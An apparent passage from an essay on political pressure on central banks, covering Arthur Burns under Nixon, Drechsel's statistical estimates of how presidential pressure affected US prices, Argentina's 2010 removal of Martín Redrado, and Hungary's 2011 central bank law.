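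Weise agrees with DiCecio and Nelson that Burns thought the Fed could force inflation down by causing mass unemployment. DiCecio and Nelson say he expected the drop in inflation to be temporary, while Weise says he expected the public not to tolerate the unemployment. Burns combined the two arguments in a 1970 speech to the American Bankers Association, which Weise quotes. Burns said that trying to offset rising costs with tight policy would risk a serious recession, and that "the outcries of an enraged citizenry" would then force the government to ease.

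*Political Pressures on Monetary Policy during the US Great Inflation* (Weise, 2012), the published version of the study, adds a statistical test and finds that references to politics at committee meetings correlate with how tight or loose policy was. This is better evidence than a few striking quotations, but the correlation could arise in other ways. For example, rising unemployment makes politicians complain and also gives a central bank ordinary reasons to ease. The paper also describes a climate of opinion in Congress, the White House and the country, which is different from Nixon's personal influence on Burns.

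The views of other committee members offer some evidence about Burns's motives in the winter of 1971–72. Hayes's call for caution suggests that the economic figures alone did not require an easing, though he had long favoured tighter policy. Brimmer had clashed with Burns and had several times voted for higher rates when Burns had not. Yet according to Hughes, Brimmer never believed, either then or after Burns's death, that Burns was holding rates down to help Nixon. Brimmer's view is good evidence of how Burns behaved in committee because he was an opponent, but he was not part of the calls with Nixon.

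Hughes himself goes too far when he writes that there is no evidence that Burns kept rates low in 1972 to please the president. He does not discuss the call of 10 December 1971, in which Burns told Nixon that time was short. Hughes is more persuasive about 1970. The bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central that June threatened the market for short-term loans between large companies. Burns had good reason to keep credit flowing, and this accounts for some of the easing that Abrams attributes to the election.

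Changes in the discount rate add little evidence on whether Burns was coerced. The Fed kept the rate at 4.5% through the election and had raised it to 7.5% a year later, but like the rise in the federal funds rate, this could simply have been a response to the boom.

### Policy after Nixon

Nixon resigned in August 1974, and Burns stayed at the Fed under Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. If Nixon had been the main cause of easy money, policy should have tightened after he left and stayed tighter.

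*The Burns Disinflation of 1974* (Lubik, Matthes and Sablik, Richmond Fed, 2016) models a Fed that does not know how the economy works and learns from the data available at the time, including their errors. In the model, the policy rate begins to respond to inflation strongly enough to satisfy the Taylor principle in late 1974, and continues to do so for about a year. Burns was unpopular for tight money in this period. Hughes quotes the economist James Tobin's complaint that Burns seemed "determined to go down in history as the man who broke inflation".

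But the Fed began raising rates well before Nixon resigned, and it partly retreated in 1975, after he had left office. Lubik and colleagues attribute the retreat partly to bad data. The first figures showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 10% in early 1975, which later revisions cut to about 5%, and inflation appeared to be under control. They also mention political pressure to stimulate the economy. In their model, policy then moved gradually back towards fighting inflation. Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, is usually credited with ending the inflation, but in this account he completed a change that began under Burns. This is weak evidence about Burns's motives, because the model simulates what a central bank that learns over time would have done and does not use his own explanations.

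Burns's statements changed little after Nixon left office. He told Congress in 1975, 1976 and 1977 that the country would need an incomes policy. Near the end of his term he sent Carter a memorandum with 20 proposals for reducing inflation, and Hughes found that nearly half of them had appeared in the Pepperdine speech. The Romers think Burns had moved towards a more orthodox view by the mid-1970s, because he warned of inflationary pressure in 1977. DiCecio and Nelson reply that he was worried about the speed of the recovery, as the term βΔy implies, and that he still saw "considerable slack in the economy". They add that the Romers admit they cannot reconcile this change in his views with the easy policy of 1976 and 1977. Burns would probably not have defended the theory for so long if he had adopted it only to satisfy Nixon. But political pressure continued after Nixon, so Weise's explanation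 could also account for easy money under Ford and Carter.

Burns gave his own explanation in a 1979 lecture, "The Anguish of Central Banking", which Weise quotes at length. He said the Fed had always "had the power to abort the inflation" but had been "caught up in the philosophic and political currents" of the time. Whenever it tested how far it could go against inflation, he said, it provoked "violent criticism" from the executive branch and Congress. He conceded that the Fed might sometimes have overestimated the risks of going further.

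The lecture is good evidence that Burns thought about political limits, but he gave it after leaving office, when blaming the whole political system was more comfortable than blaming himself. It also fits poorly with what he said as chairman. When a congressman asked him in 1976 what would have happened if money had grown at a rate consistent with stable prices, Burns replied that nobody could ever answer that question.

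### Why the motive is hard to settle

The evidence best fits the view that Nixon pushed Burns in a direction he already leaned. Coercion alone does not explain why Burns spent 1970 and early 1971 campaigning for a policy the White House opposed, or why he refused to lower rates when Nixon asked. Burns's theory explains why he thought easing was safe under the controls, but not why he was in such a hurry in December 1971 or why he told Nixon what he was doing to his own committee. Nixon probably affected how quickly and how far the Fed eased that winter, and Burns's beliefs made it easy for him to go along.

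It is impossible to say how much of the easing was due to Nixon's pressure and how much to Burns's own beliefs. Those beliefs conflicted with Nixon's demands before August 1971 but agreed with them afterwards, when all the disputed decisions were made. A record of Burns privately admitting that rates were too low would be strong evidence of coercion, but he could have given in without ever believing they were too low. A president who keeps asking for lower rates gives a chairman a reason to believe the forecasts that justify them, and Burns may not have known how much this had influenced him.

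## Estimating what presidential pressure did to US prices

The tapes and minutes cannot show what the Fed would have done if Nixon had left Burns alone. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) addresses this statistically, using data from 1933 to 2016 and treating late 1971 as a known case of pressure. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises US prices by about 7% over the following decade.

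### Counting meetings

The data come from the presidents' daily schedules, which record minute by minute whom the president met or telephoned. On 19 July 1980, for example, Jimmy Carter saw Paul Volcker at 10:15 for 20 minutes. Drechsel and his assistants searched the schedules of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama for contacts with Fed officials. Maryland Today's *UMD Study* reports that one assistant spent a week in Texas photographing George H. W. Bush's schedules.

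US presidents had more than 800 recorded meetings and calls with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chairman. Nixon had 160 in five and a half years, and Bill Clinton had six in eight years. Nixon and Burns met or spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. The average for the whole period studied is three a quarter.

This count gives a threat the same weight as a question about a recession or an invitation to a banquet, so it does not measure pressure. Contacts also respond to the economy. Drechsel finds that ordinary monetary easing increases them slightly, by fewer than two a quarter, perhaps because higher inflation gives the president a reason to call. A correlation between contacts and inflation could therefore reflect causation in either direction.

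### How the model picks out pressure

A vector autoregression is a set of equations that predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. This one uses the previous eight quarters of data on six variables: the number of contacts, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills (standing in for the policy rate), the price level, real GDP, government spending and the budget deficit. The differences between the actual and predicted values are called surprises. The surprises in contacts therefore exclude any contacts that could be predicted from past inflation or a past recession. In one quarter, for example, there might be five more contacts than predicted and an interest rate half a percentage point lower than predicted.

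The equations don't show what caused those surprises. Bad news about jobs could have prompted both the meetings and the rate cut, or the president could have demanded the cut at the meetings. A structural vector autoregression adds assumptions to divide the surprises among separate causes, called shocks. The computer tries many possible divisions and keeps those that satisfy the assumptions. Many do, so the result is a range of answers.

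Drechsel's first set of assumptions, called sign restrictions, concerns the direction in which variables move. A pressure shock must:

- raise the number of contacts in the quarter when it occurs
- lower the Treasury bill rate in that quarter and the next
- raise the price level in that quarter and the next.

Output may move either way. Economists already used the second and third restrictions to identify ordinary monetary easing, and Drechsel added the first.

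Meetings and rate cuts can still coincide without one causing the other, so he adds a narrative restriction, an assumption taken from the historical record. In the last two quarters of 1971, the pressure shock must account for more of the movement in contacts than all the other shocks combined. This rules out any division of the surprises in which Nixon was calling Burns mainly about something else, such as unemployment. For every other quarter, the model estimates how much of the contact was pressure. The result depends on the narrative restriction, because with the sign restrictions alone, the estimated effect on prices is near zero after three quarters and very uncertain.

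The method assumes that Nixon met Burns for political reasons and that policy eased as a result. The tapes support the first assumption well, but the second is the disputed question of the previous section. Drechsel offers two pieces of evidence that Burns gave in. Christina and David Romer had estimated the part of each interest rate change that economic conditions could not explain, and they found more than 150 basis points of such easing in the last quarter of 1971 alone. Dissenting votes on the committee also changed direction. From Burns's arrival to Nixon's re-election, 20 of 22 dissents favoured tighter policy, but from then until Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 favoured easier policy.

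Both facts fit a chairman who eased for Nixon and then overcorrected, but they also fit one who sincerely believed that price controls had made easing safe. Acting on that mistaken belief would also produce easing that economic conditions do not explain. In the Macro Musings podcast episode *Thomas Drechsel on the Effects of Political Pressure*, Drechsel accepted that it is "not crystal clear" that Burns gave in. If Burns eased mostly out of conviction, the model's estimate of Nixon's effect includes some inflation that Burns would have caused anyway.

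### The size of the effect

In the estimates, a shock adds ten contacts in one quarter, and contacts return to normal after about two years. The Treasury bill rate falls by roughly 100 basis points, and prices climb slowly until they are about 4% higher after several years. Output and unemployment show no clear change.

The 7% figure is based on Nixon's 34 contacts with Burns in six months. Half of that is 17, or 1.7 times the ten-contact shock, and 1.7 × 4% = 6.8%. Drechsel notes that this treats all 17 contacts as pressure. But two ordinary quarters would have included about six contacts anyway. Subtracting those six from Nixon's 34 before halving leaves 14, which gives 5.6%. Some of the second quarter's contacts would also have followed from the first quarter's without new pressure, because a burst of contacts takes two years to fade in the model. Drechsel's 2024 working paper, *Estimating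 the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, gave a figure of more than 8%, which the 2026 version replaces.

By the same arithmetic, Nixon's full pressure raised prices by about 14%. American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so even on this estimate most of the inflation had other causes.

The price estimate is also fairly uncertain. At several horizons, the middle 68% of the model's estimates lies entirely above zero, which implies at least an 84% probability that pressure raised prices, if the assumptions hold. This is good evidence, though weaker than the 95% many researchers ask for.

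The estimated effect on output is close to zero, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a modest boom. Drechsel concludes that pressure fails to give presidents the stimulus they want. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on prices, and Nixon needed a boom only until November 1972. Drechsel notes that Nixon's approval rating reached 62% around the election, and suggests that cheaper mortgages could please important groups of voters even if total output did not rise.

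The model also estimates that pressure contributed a lot to inflation in the 1970s, including under Gerald Ford and Carter, a meaningful amount under Lyndon Johnson and almost nothing under Clinton. This supports Weise's view that political pressure on the Fed outlasted Nixon. The written evidence for Ford and Carter is thin, but it includes Ford's statement to Congress in 1974 that the Fed's chairman had personally assured him that money and credit would expand enough for the economy's needs. The model also shows some pressure under Obama, but Drechsel thinks this result may reflect the Fed's unusual policies after the financial crisis rather than political influence. The estimates for other periods could contain similar errors.

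### Pressure compared with ordinary easing

Drechsel ran the same model on data up to 1987 for an ordinary monetary easing, scaled to the same initial fall in interest rates. Prices rose but were back to normal within a few quarters, and output was about 2% higher after two years. Pressure therefore seems to produce more inflation and less growth than an ordinary rate cut of the same size.

His explanation starts from two equations, which in simplified notation are

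i = (response to the economy) + φx + εᵢ

x = (response to the economy) + ψi + εₓ

Here i is the interest rate and x is the number of contacts. φ is the effect of contacts on the interest rate, and ψ is the effect of the interest rate on contacts. εₓ is a pressure shock, and εᵢ is any other surprise in monetary policy. A researcher who has no data on contacts, but correctly allows for the economy, will measure the policy surprise as

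(φεₓ + εᵢ) / (1 − φψ)

This mixes political pressure with everything else, unless φ is zero and contacts have no effect on rates. Drechsel finds that pressure shocks account for almost 7% of the variation in the Romers' measure of policy surprises. With data on contacts, he can separate the two shocks. He can also allow contacts to affect prices directly, as they might if the public notices the pressure and expects more inflation.

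In *Discussion*, conference slides on an earlier draft, Handlan (2024) connects this to the inflation-bias model, where only surprise inflation raises output. Handlan says news of the pressure "ruined the surprise". In the first section's example, the pliant banker's year of extra output would disappear, and inflation would go straight to 8%.

The evidence on expectations comes from the Livingston Survey, which has collected economists' forecasts twice a year since 1946. Five to six years after a pressure shock that lowers interest rates by 100 basis points, expected inflation is about 4 percentage points higher, compared with about one point after an ordinary easing of the same size. Forecasters also disagree more after a pressure shock. But expectations begin to rise only after about three years. Drechsel interprets this delay to mean that people connect inflation with politics once inflation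 is already high and the press is arguing about its causes.

This delay is a problem for the explanation. Ordinary easing raises output by about the second year, before expectations have moved, so rising expectations can't explain why pressure doesn't. The forecasters may have been reacting to inflation they had already seen. The size of the rise in expectations is also odd. Expected inflation rises by 4 points a year, while prices in the main model rise by only about 4% in total over several years. The two estimates use different methods and periods, but the gap is large.

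Drechsel also counted articles about presidential pressure in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Coverage did not closely follow the number of contacts from year to year, but it rose in the years after contacts became frequent. When he re-estimated the model for pressure that also led to more coverage, prices rose by over 8% instead of 4% for the same cut in interest rates. This fits the idea that visible pressure does more harm. However, this version of the model requires coverage to be higher four years after the shock. Newspapers probably write more about the Fed when inflation is high, so the requirement could favour shocks that were followed by inflation for some other reason.

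### Other explanations for the inflation

Many other things affected prices in and after 1971. Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold that August, on the same day he announced the price controls, and an oil embargo followed in 1973. To test whether a different event in late 1971 could explain his result, Drechsel removed the contacts from the model and looked for any shock that was the main driver of inflation in those two quarters. The table compares this test with his other versions.

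| Version | Prices | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | About 4% higher after several years | Near zero, very uncertain |
| Sign restrictions without the 1971 assumption | Near zero after three quarters, very uncertain | Very uncertain |
| Contacts only, no sign or narrative restrictions | 4% to 5% higher after several years | No clear change |
| Late 1971 marked as an event, no contact data | Higher after two years | Higher, but mostly not statistically significant |
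| General "1971 shock", no contact data | Brief rise | Strong rise |

The general 1971 shock has a short-lived effect on prices, which counts against the end of gold convertibility as the explanation. The test is less suited to price controls because it is designed to detect something that pushed inflation up in late 1971. The controls held prices down then, and prices rose in 1973 and 1974 as the government lifted the controls. A model that attributes this delayed rise to events in late 1971 could easily attribute the effect of the controls to pressure.

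The oil embargo raises a similar difficulty. Drechsel added oil prices to the model and found the same effect of pressure. Handlan had warned that this might not be enough, because if the model doesn't restrict the role of oil prices, its estimates could still attribute inflation that came from oil to the 1971 pressure. Handlan proposed a further restriction that would tie 1973 inflation to the embargo.

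The sign restrictions require prices to rise, so another objection is that they assume the answer. But the requirement covers only the first two quarters, and most of the estimated rise comes later. The version in the third row of the table has no such requirement, and prices still rise. But its interest rate falls by only about 50 basis points, after a delay of a year, so it may not be capturing the same kind of event.

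To avoid relying on Nixon alone, Drechsel added two episodes from Johnson's presidency. In late 1965 Johnson summoned William McChesney Martin to his Texas ranch and reportedly assaulted him in an argument over interest rates. In early 1967 the Fed eased, reportedly in return for Johnson's promise to get a tax increase through Congress. With these episodes included, the estimated effect on prices is about as strong as before. This is somewhat reassuring, but Martin did not give in to the pressure in 1965, and the 1967 easing came while Johnson was also expanding government programmes.

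### Pressure that the schedules miss

The result also depends on the years before the Fed's 1951 agreement with the Treasury, when the Fed was not formally independent and had much less freedom to set interest rates. When Drechsel drops those years, the effect on prices weakens, and he wrote in slides presented in June 2024 that starting the data in 1952 "gives different results". The 7% estimate is therefore an uncertain guide to what pressure would do to a Fed with legal protection.

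Cain (2026), in *By Loyalty and Leverage*, used the same contact counts to study the Fed's decisions instead of prices. About 1.7 more contacts in a month were associated with a 0.08-point lower change in the federal funds rate, but the 95% interval, −0.18 to 0.02, included zero. Between 2008 and 2016, the Fed chair's interest rate projections were also lower after more contacts, while those of most other governors showed no clear relationship. Cain warns that some omitted factor probably affects the funds rate estimate.

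A count of meetings also misses pressure that reaches the Fed by other routes, such as Shultz's conversations with Burns and the White House leaks to newspapers. *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) measured public pressure instead, using Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. A call for lower rates reduced the market's near-term interest-rate expectations by about one basis point and left its inflation expectations unchanged. This is consistent with Drechsel's findings, because a study of daily market movements would miss an effect that takes three years to appear. But it suggests that investors since 1988 have not treated each new demand as a threat to stable prices.

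In another version of the model, Drechsel treats pressure as a hidden variable that makes contacts more likely, and estimates it from the data. The estimates are fairly precise for the 1960s and 1970s. From 1987 onwards, when Alan Greenspan became chairman and contacts almost ceased, the range of estimates nearly always includes zero. Trump's schedules are not yet public, but the Fed chairs' calendars show nine contacts in his first term, about half as many as Nixon had with Burns in a single quarter of 1971. Trump put most of his pressure on Powell in public, so a count of private meetings misses most of it.

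## Argentina's 2010 dismissal of Martín Redrado over the use of reserves

Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, and the governor of its central bank, Martín Redrado, fought over the bank's dollars, and interest rates played little part. Because both sides used decrees and lawsuits, their dispute is much better documented than Nixon's pressure on Burns, which historians had to piece together from tapes, minutes and diaries.

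### Why the government wanted the reserves

Foreign-exchange reserves are a central bank's foreign assets, mostly in dollars. Argentina's central bank built its reserves largely by buying dollars from exporters with newly issued pesos. It can sell the dollars to support the peso when investors pull out their money, and the country can use them to pay for imports and foreign debt for a while if foreign lending stops.

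A government collects taxes in its own currency, so if it owes dollars, it must buy them, borrow them or get them from the central bank. Argentina had defaulted in 2001, and in 2010 it could still borrow abroad only at high rates, if at all. World Finance's *Argentine president fires central bank chief* put the debt payments due that year at $13 billion and reported economists' estimates that the government was $2 billion to $7 billion short.

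On 14 December 2009 Fernández signed *Decreto Nº 2010/2009* (2009), published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial de la República Argentina. It created the Bicentennial Fund and ordered the central bank to transfer $6,569 million to the Treasury, about 14% of its reserves. International lenders such as the World Bank were to receive $2,187 million of this, and private creditors $4,382 million. In return, the bank would get a ten-year Treasury note that it could not sell. The note would pay whatever the reserves earned, up to a ceiling one percentage point below LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lent to one another. One-year dollar LIBOR was then about 1%, so the note would pay almost nothing.

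Fernández argued in the decree that the reserves had grown from $8,245 million in early 2003 to $47,539 million and were earning less than 0.5% a year. Borrowing would indeed have cost the government far more than the reserves earned. At 10%, the Treasury would have paid $657 million a year in interest on $6,569 million, while the same dollars earned the bank less than $33 million. She also expected that showing Argentina could pay its debts would lower borrowing costs for the government and for Argentine companies. World Finance reported that the announcement had added to a rally in Argentine bonds, which is some evidence for this, although investors may just have been pleased that they would be paid in 2010.

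But reserves earn little because they have to be safe and easy to sell, and a country holds them partly as insurance. The swap could also add to inflation, because a Treasury that gets dollars in exchange for a note can spend the pesos it would otherwise have used to buy them.

### Redrado's refusal and removal

Redrado had not always objected to this kind of payment. In January 2006, when the government used $9,530 million of reserves to repay the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he said publicly that the effect on the central bank's balance sheet was "absolutely neutral". Fernández's supporters in Congress quoted this against him four years later. But the IMF payment had a firmer legal basis, because Congress had ratified the decree behind it.

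In New York, creditors who had rejected Argentina's offers after the default were also trying to seize the central bank's assets, arguing that the bank was an arm of the government. Using reserves to pay the government's private creditors would have strengthened that argument.

Redrado did nothing about the transfer for three weeks. According to the timeline in Euromoney's *The end of the Redrado era* (2010), the government asked him to resign on 6 January 2010 and he refused. The next day Fernández removed him by decree for misconduct. On 8 January he persuaded María José Sarmiento, the judge on duty for the summer recess, to suspend the Bicentennial Fund and his removal, and he returned to his post.

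The government appealed and partly succeeded. MercoPress' *Argentine courts ratify the freeze on use of Central Bank reserves* (2010) reports that the appeals court ruled on 22 January that the reserves should stay frozen, because the government had not justified the urgency it claimed. The judges changed Sarmiento's order on Redrado's job, holding that Fernández could not appoint a governor until a congressional committee had considered the matter. She had already asked for the committee's opinion that week, but her government stressed that it would not be binding. Redrado responded by demanding that she first revoke the decree removing him, according to MercoPress' *Redrado conditions participation before congressional advisory committee* (2010).

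Redrado resigned at the end of January, and Mercedes Marcó del Pont, the head of the state-owned Banco de la Nación, took over on 3 February.

### The legal arguments

Both presidential orders were emergency decrees. Argentina's constitution lets the president make law only when exceptional circumstances make the normal procedure impossible. An emergency decree takes effect at once and lapses only if both chambers of Congress reject it. Even then, rights that people acquired under it survive, so if Congress had rejected the Fund after the Treasury paid its creditors, that would probably not have brought the dollars back.

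The central bank's charter allowed the president to remove a governor for misconduct or breach of duty, after hearing the advice of a congressional committee. Fernández skipped that step. *Orden del Día Nº 117* (2010), from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house, contains the fullest statement of both sides. It prints two opposing reports on the removal, each signed by eight members of the standing committee that reviews emergency decrees, which is separate from the committee that advises on governors.

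Fernández's supporters argued that the Fund decree had the force of law and that a central bank governor has no power to decide which laws are constitutional. The bank's charter required him to uphold national laws. They accused him of trying to cancel a board meeting called for 7 January, and cited a warning from the bank's legal manager that an official who refuses to carry out a law may be committing a crime. Miguel Pesce, the bank's vice-president, similarly argued in MercoPress' *Mrs. Kirchner gets her way and will pay debts with Central Bank* (2010) that an independent bank is still subject to the constitution.

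The government defended dismissing Redrado without consulting the congressional committee by pointing out that Congress was in recess and that the committee's advice was not binding. It also cited President Fernando de la Rúa's removal of an earlier governor in 2001. That precedent was weaker than the government suggested, because in 2001 the committee had met and given its opinion.

The opposition replied that nothing was urgent, since the largest debt payments fell in August, Congress would reconvene on 1 March, and Fernández could have recalled it sooner. They argued that she was legally required to seek advice even if she expected to disregard it, and that advice could be useful without being binding. They also rejected her claim that the bank had fallen into anarchy, since it had a governor who was doing his job. They added that refusing to obey the Fund decree could not be misconduct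 if the decree was invalid.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the exchange was a loan. The charter prohibited the bank from lending to the government, apart from limited temporary advances. Fernández declared in the decree that the new note was an investment of reserves and fell outside this prohibition. But the charter called for reserves to be invested in sound, liquid securities, and the bank could not quickly raise cash from a note that it was not allowed to sell for ten years. This was the weakest part of the government's case. Its argument that Redrado had to obey the decree was stronger, because the charter never gave the governor the power to disregard any decree he thought unlawful.

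### How the government got the reserves

On 1 March, the day Congress reconvened, Fernández repealed the Bicentennial Fund and replaced it with two decrees. They appear in the *Primera Sección* (2010) of the Boletín Oficial de la República Argentina, along with economy ministry resolutions opening the accounts to receive the money.

One decree, an ordinary one, took the same $2,187 million for international lenders. The government had never needed an emergency decree for this third of the original Fund, because since 2005 the law had allowed it to pay such lenders from any reserves beyond those needed to back the pesos in circulation and the commercial banks' deposits at the central bank. The other was a new emergency decree that created a fund for private creditors. For both payments, the central bank would again receive notes that it could not sell.

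Opposition deputies went back to court, and a judge suspended the fund for private creditors. On 30 March the federal appeals court for administrative cases (Cámara Nacional de Apelaciones en lo Contencioso Administrativo Federal) lifted that suspension by two votes to one in *Camaño, Graciela –Inc. Med. (3-III-10) y otros c/ EN* (2010). In their first lawsuit, the deputies had complained that Fernández denied them a chance to vote by issuing the December decree two working days after Congress's session ended. The majority held that the deputies had no standing to sue because Congress was now sitting and they could vote there.

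The judges did not think the decree was lawful. Néstor Buján, in the majority, wrote that the president had illegitimately taken over Congress's power, but that the deputies had not stopped her because they could not assemble a majority. The dissenting judge, Pedro Coviello, also doubted that the decrees were constitutional, but he would have kept the freeze only until midnight on 31 March, a day longer than his colleagues.

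The courts therefore gave Redrado about three more weeks and held up the first transfer for a little over seven weeks. They were protecting Congress's chance to vote, so the protection ended once Congress could meet. Fernández then had to avoid defeat in only one of the two chambers, and nobody with Redrado's authority was left at the bank to refuse. This single case shows that a determined government can get past both a charter and a court order in this way, but not how often courts fail. The outcome might have been different if Redrado had stayed until his term ended in September, or if the opposition had controlled both chambers.

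### The new charter and the bank's balance sheet

Marcó del Pont needed little persuading. As a member of Congress she had proposed widening the bank's mandate, and as governor she publicly rejected the idea that issuing money causes inflation. This belief, like Burns's theory that unions and companies caused inflation, made it easier to give the government what it wanted.

Congress rewrote the central bank's charter in March 2012. Until then the bank's main duty had been to preserve the value of the currency. The new law required it to promote monetary stability, financial stability, employment and economic development with social equity, within the government's policies. It also raised the limit on advances to the Treasury and let the bank's board decide what level of reserves the country needed, which removed the fixed link between reserves and the money supply.

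The reform kept the language of independence. The law still bars the bank from accepting obligations that restrict its powers unless Congress expressly authorises them (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2012). The reference to government policies and the easier lending are more worrying than the wider mandate, because they weakened the bank's grounds for refusing the Treasury. A wider mandate is not in itself a sign of capture, since the Fed also has to pursue employment and Argentina's elected Congress passed the law.

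The Treasury kept drawing on reserves to pay its debts each year until 2015. Reserves peaked at about $52 billion in early 2011 and had fallen to about $25 billion by the end of 2015. By then the central bank held more in unsellable Treasury notes than in reserves. The notes kept its balance sheet looking healthy, but it could not use them to defend the peso. Reserves also fell because Argentines were moving their savings into dollars, even after the government restricted foreign currency purchases in late 2011, and because the country was importing more energy.

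### The false price index

The government had been interfering with INDEC, the national statistics office, since before the dispute over reserves. In January 2007 it replaced the official in charge of INDEC's consumer price index. Official inflation then stayed near 10% or below for most of the next seven years, while private economists estimated the rate at 20% to 30% in most years. When legislators in the Cámara de Diputados de la Provincia de Buenos Aires protested at Redrado's treatment, they added the central bank to a list of damaged institutions that began with INDEC.

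Over five years, prices rise by 61% if annual inflation is 10%, but they triple if it is 25%. Savings that earn 12% a year gain slightly in purchasing power at the lower rate and lose about a tenth of it each year at the higher one. The false figures also saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index.

Several groups measured inflation independently of INDEC. Some provinces kept publishing their own price indexes, and private consultancies sent people to shops to record prices. The economist Alberto Cavallo wrote software that collected the online prices of large supermarkets every day from October 2007 to March 2011. His results roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but were nearly three times the official figure in Argentina. The comparison is convincing because a fault in his method should have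 shown up in the other four countries too, although supermarket prices leave out rents and most services.

In 2011 the government began fining consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then published a monthly average of the estimates without naming the firms. The IMF censured Argentina in 2013 for its inaccurate data, and the government introduced a new index the following year. Anyone using official inflation to judge whether the central bank had been captured would have missed most of what was happening.

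The private estimates also complicate Redrado's reputation as a defender of sound money. Many of them put inflation above 20% in 2008, when he was governor and had a legal duty to preserve the value of the peso. Inflation stayed at similar rates after he left and approached 40% in 2014, following a large devaluation. His removal made it easier for the Treasury to take reserves, but it can't explain why inflation was already high.

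### Independence since 2015

Later governments changed their policies towards the bank, but it remained exposed to political pressure. Mauricio Macri, who became president in December 2015, appointed a governor committed to inflation targeting, Federico Sturzenegger. But in December 2017 Macri's ministers announced higher inflation targets at a press conference with Sturzenegger beside them, and he resigned six months later as the peso fell. Pesce, who had argued in 2010 that the bank must obey, was its governor from 2019 to 2023. Javier Milei won the presidency in 2023 after promising to abolish the bank.

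The charter gives governors a six-year term. As of 2026, nobody appointed since Redrado has completed one.

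## Hungary's 2011 central bank law and Orbán's takeover of the National Bank

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution. Orbán had promised to sack András Simor, the governor of the National Bank of Hungary (MNB, its Hungarian initials), and called him an "offshore knight" because he had held investments in Cyprus, according to GlobalMarkets' *Central Bank Governor of the Year for Emerging Europe 2010* (2010). But Hungary belongs to the European Union, whose treaties forbid governments to instruct central bankers, or to dismiss a governor except for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Simor's term ran until March 2013, and he refused to leave early.

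The previous Socialist government had also tried to gain influence over the central bank. It failed to oust Simor's predecessor, and in 2005 it gave the prime minister the right to add four members to the Monetary Council, which sets interest rates. Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi* (2005) calls the change controversial.

### Pay and the first appointments

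In June 2010 Orbán announced a limit on public-sector pay of 2 million forints a month, ten times the average wage. The limit would cut Simor's pay by about 75% and also reduce the pay of his deputies and the council. The European Central Bank (ECB) objected that the government could not cut pay at the MNB without involving the bank, since a central bank that cannot keep qualified staff cannot work independently. XpatLoop's *ECB Tells Hungarian Gov't To Keep Hands Off Central Bank Salaries* (2010) adds that Hungary asked for the ECB's opinion on 1 July and planned to pass the law by 19 July.

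According to BOON (2010), the government replied that the pay limit covered every institution financed from the budget and so did not single out the MNB. Simor answered in *Governor Simor's letter to the Prime Minister* that the MNB was a state-owned company and that managers of other state-owned companies and banks had kept their pay. This is a good answer to the claim of equal treatment, though a limit on public pay would have been popular during a budget squeeze whoever ran the central bank.

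Early in 2011 parliament took away Simor's right to nominate two of the four outside members of the seven-seat council. Fidesz filled all four seats that March, which left Simor and his two deputies in a minority. Simor said a senior official had asked him a few weeks earlier whether he wanted to resign. When he said no, the official asked if he knew there would be "tough battles ahead", according to Szakacs and Dunai.

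The new members at first sounded tough on inflation. One called it the "number one enemy", and the forint barely moved. In *Hungary govt seeks to reassure mkts with cbank nominees* (Szakacs and Peto, 2011), a Nordea analyst doubted that the government would accept so much criticism to gain two extra seats and then fill them with people who did not lean towards lower rates. He turned out to be right, but only after more than a year. In late 2011, when the forint was falling, the council raised the policy rate from 6% to 7%. It kept the rate there in January 2012, although markets expected another rise. Gárdos (2012), a Budapest lawyer, reports a widespread belief that the outside members had resisted a further rise.

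### The law of December 2011

Parliament had already amended the central bank act at least ten times in two years, by Gárdos's count, when it replaced the act altogether on 30 December 2011. The new law and an accompanying constitutional provision made four main changes:

- The prime minister could propose a third deputy governor.
- The council could grow from seven members to nine.
- The governor lost sole charge of running the bank to the council and to an executive board of the governor and deputies.
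- Parliament could merge the MNB with the financial supervisor under a new president, with the governor as a vice-president.

The ECB (2011) was concerned that the government could use the extra seats to influence decisions. It objected more strongly to the merger, which it said would breach the treaty rules on dismissing governors. Under the merger, Simor would have served out his term while someone else ran the bank.

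The government could not ignore these objections entirely because it needed a loan. In November 2011 it had asked the EU and the IMF for a "security net" to reassure investors. AP's *EU, IMF halt talks with Hungary over central bank* (2011) reported that both broke off preliminary talks on 16 December over the draft law. The Hungarian Government's *Informal meeting with the IMF and EC delegations* says instead that the meeting was informal, so its end interrupted nothing. Parliament passed the law two weeks later. The Budapest share index fell 1.7% and the forint weakened, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Hungarian Parliament passes controversial Central Bank Act* (2011).

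### How Hungary satisfied Brussels

On 17 January 2012 the European Commission opened an infringement case, which could end in fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Simor offered to work for one forint a month, backdated to September 2010, if parliament corrected the pay law. The government prepared amendments to the central bank act and to the constitutional provisions that allowed the merger. After Orbán met the Commission's president in April and made further commitments, parliament passed the amendments on 6 July. The Commission closed the case on 19 July (European Commission, 2012).

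The Commission was enforcing the treaty rules on instructing and dismissing central bankers, and it was satisfied that Hungary's changes would remove the provisions that broke them. MediaLaws' *European Commission satisfied with changes to central bank statute* reproduces the April statement in which the Commission said so. The treaties let each country decide who nominates its governor and rate-setters, so Orbán could give up the power to demote Simor and keep the power to choose his successor.

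In its opinion on the amendments at the time, the MNB complained that they left in place the larger council, the third deputy governor and the council's wider powers. It also asked for members' terms to end at different times and for the governor to have a say on candidates. Staggered terms would have slowed the takeover but probably not stopped it, since Fidesz went on to win the next three elections.

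Hungary never took the loan. Investors became more willing to lend to it during 2012, and the official lenders lost their influence once Hungary no longer needed them. In August 2013 it repaid the last of what it owed the IMF from an earlier rescue.

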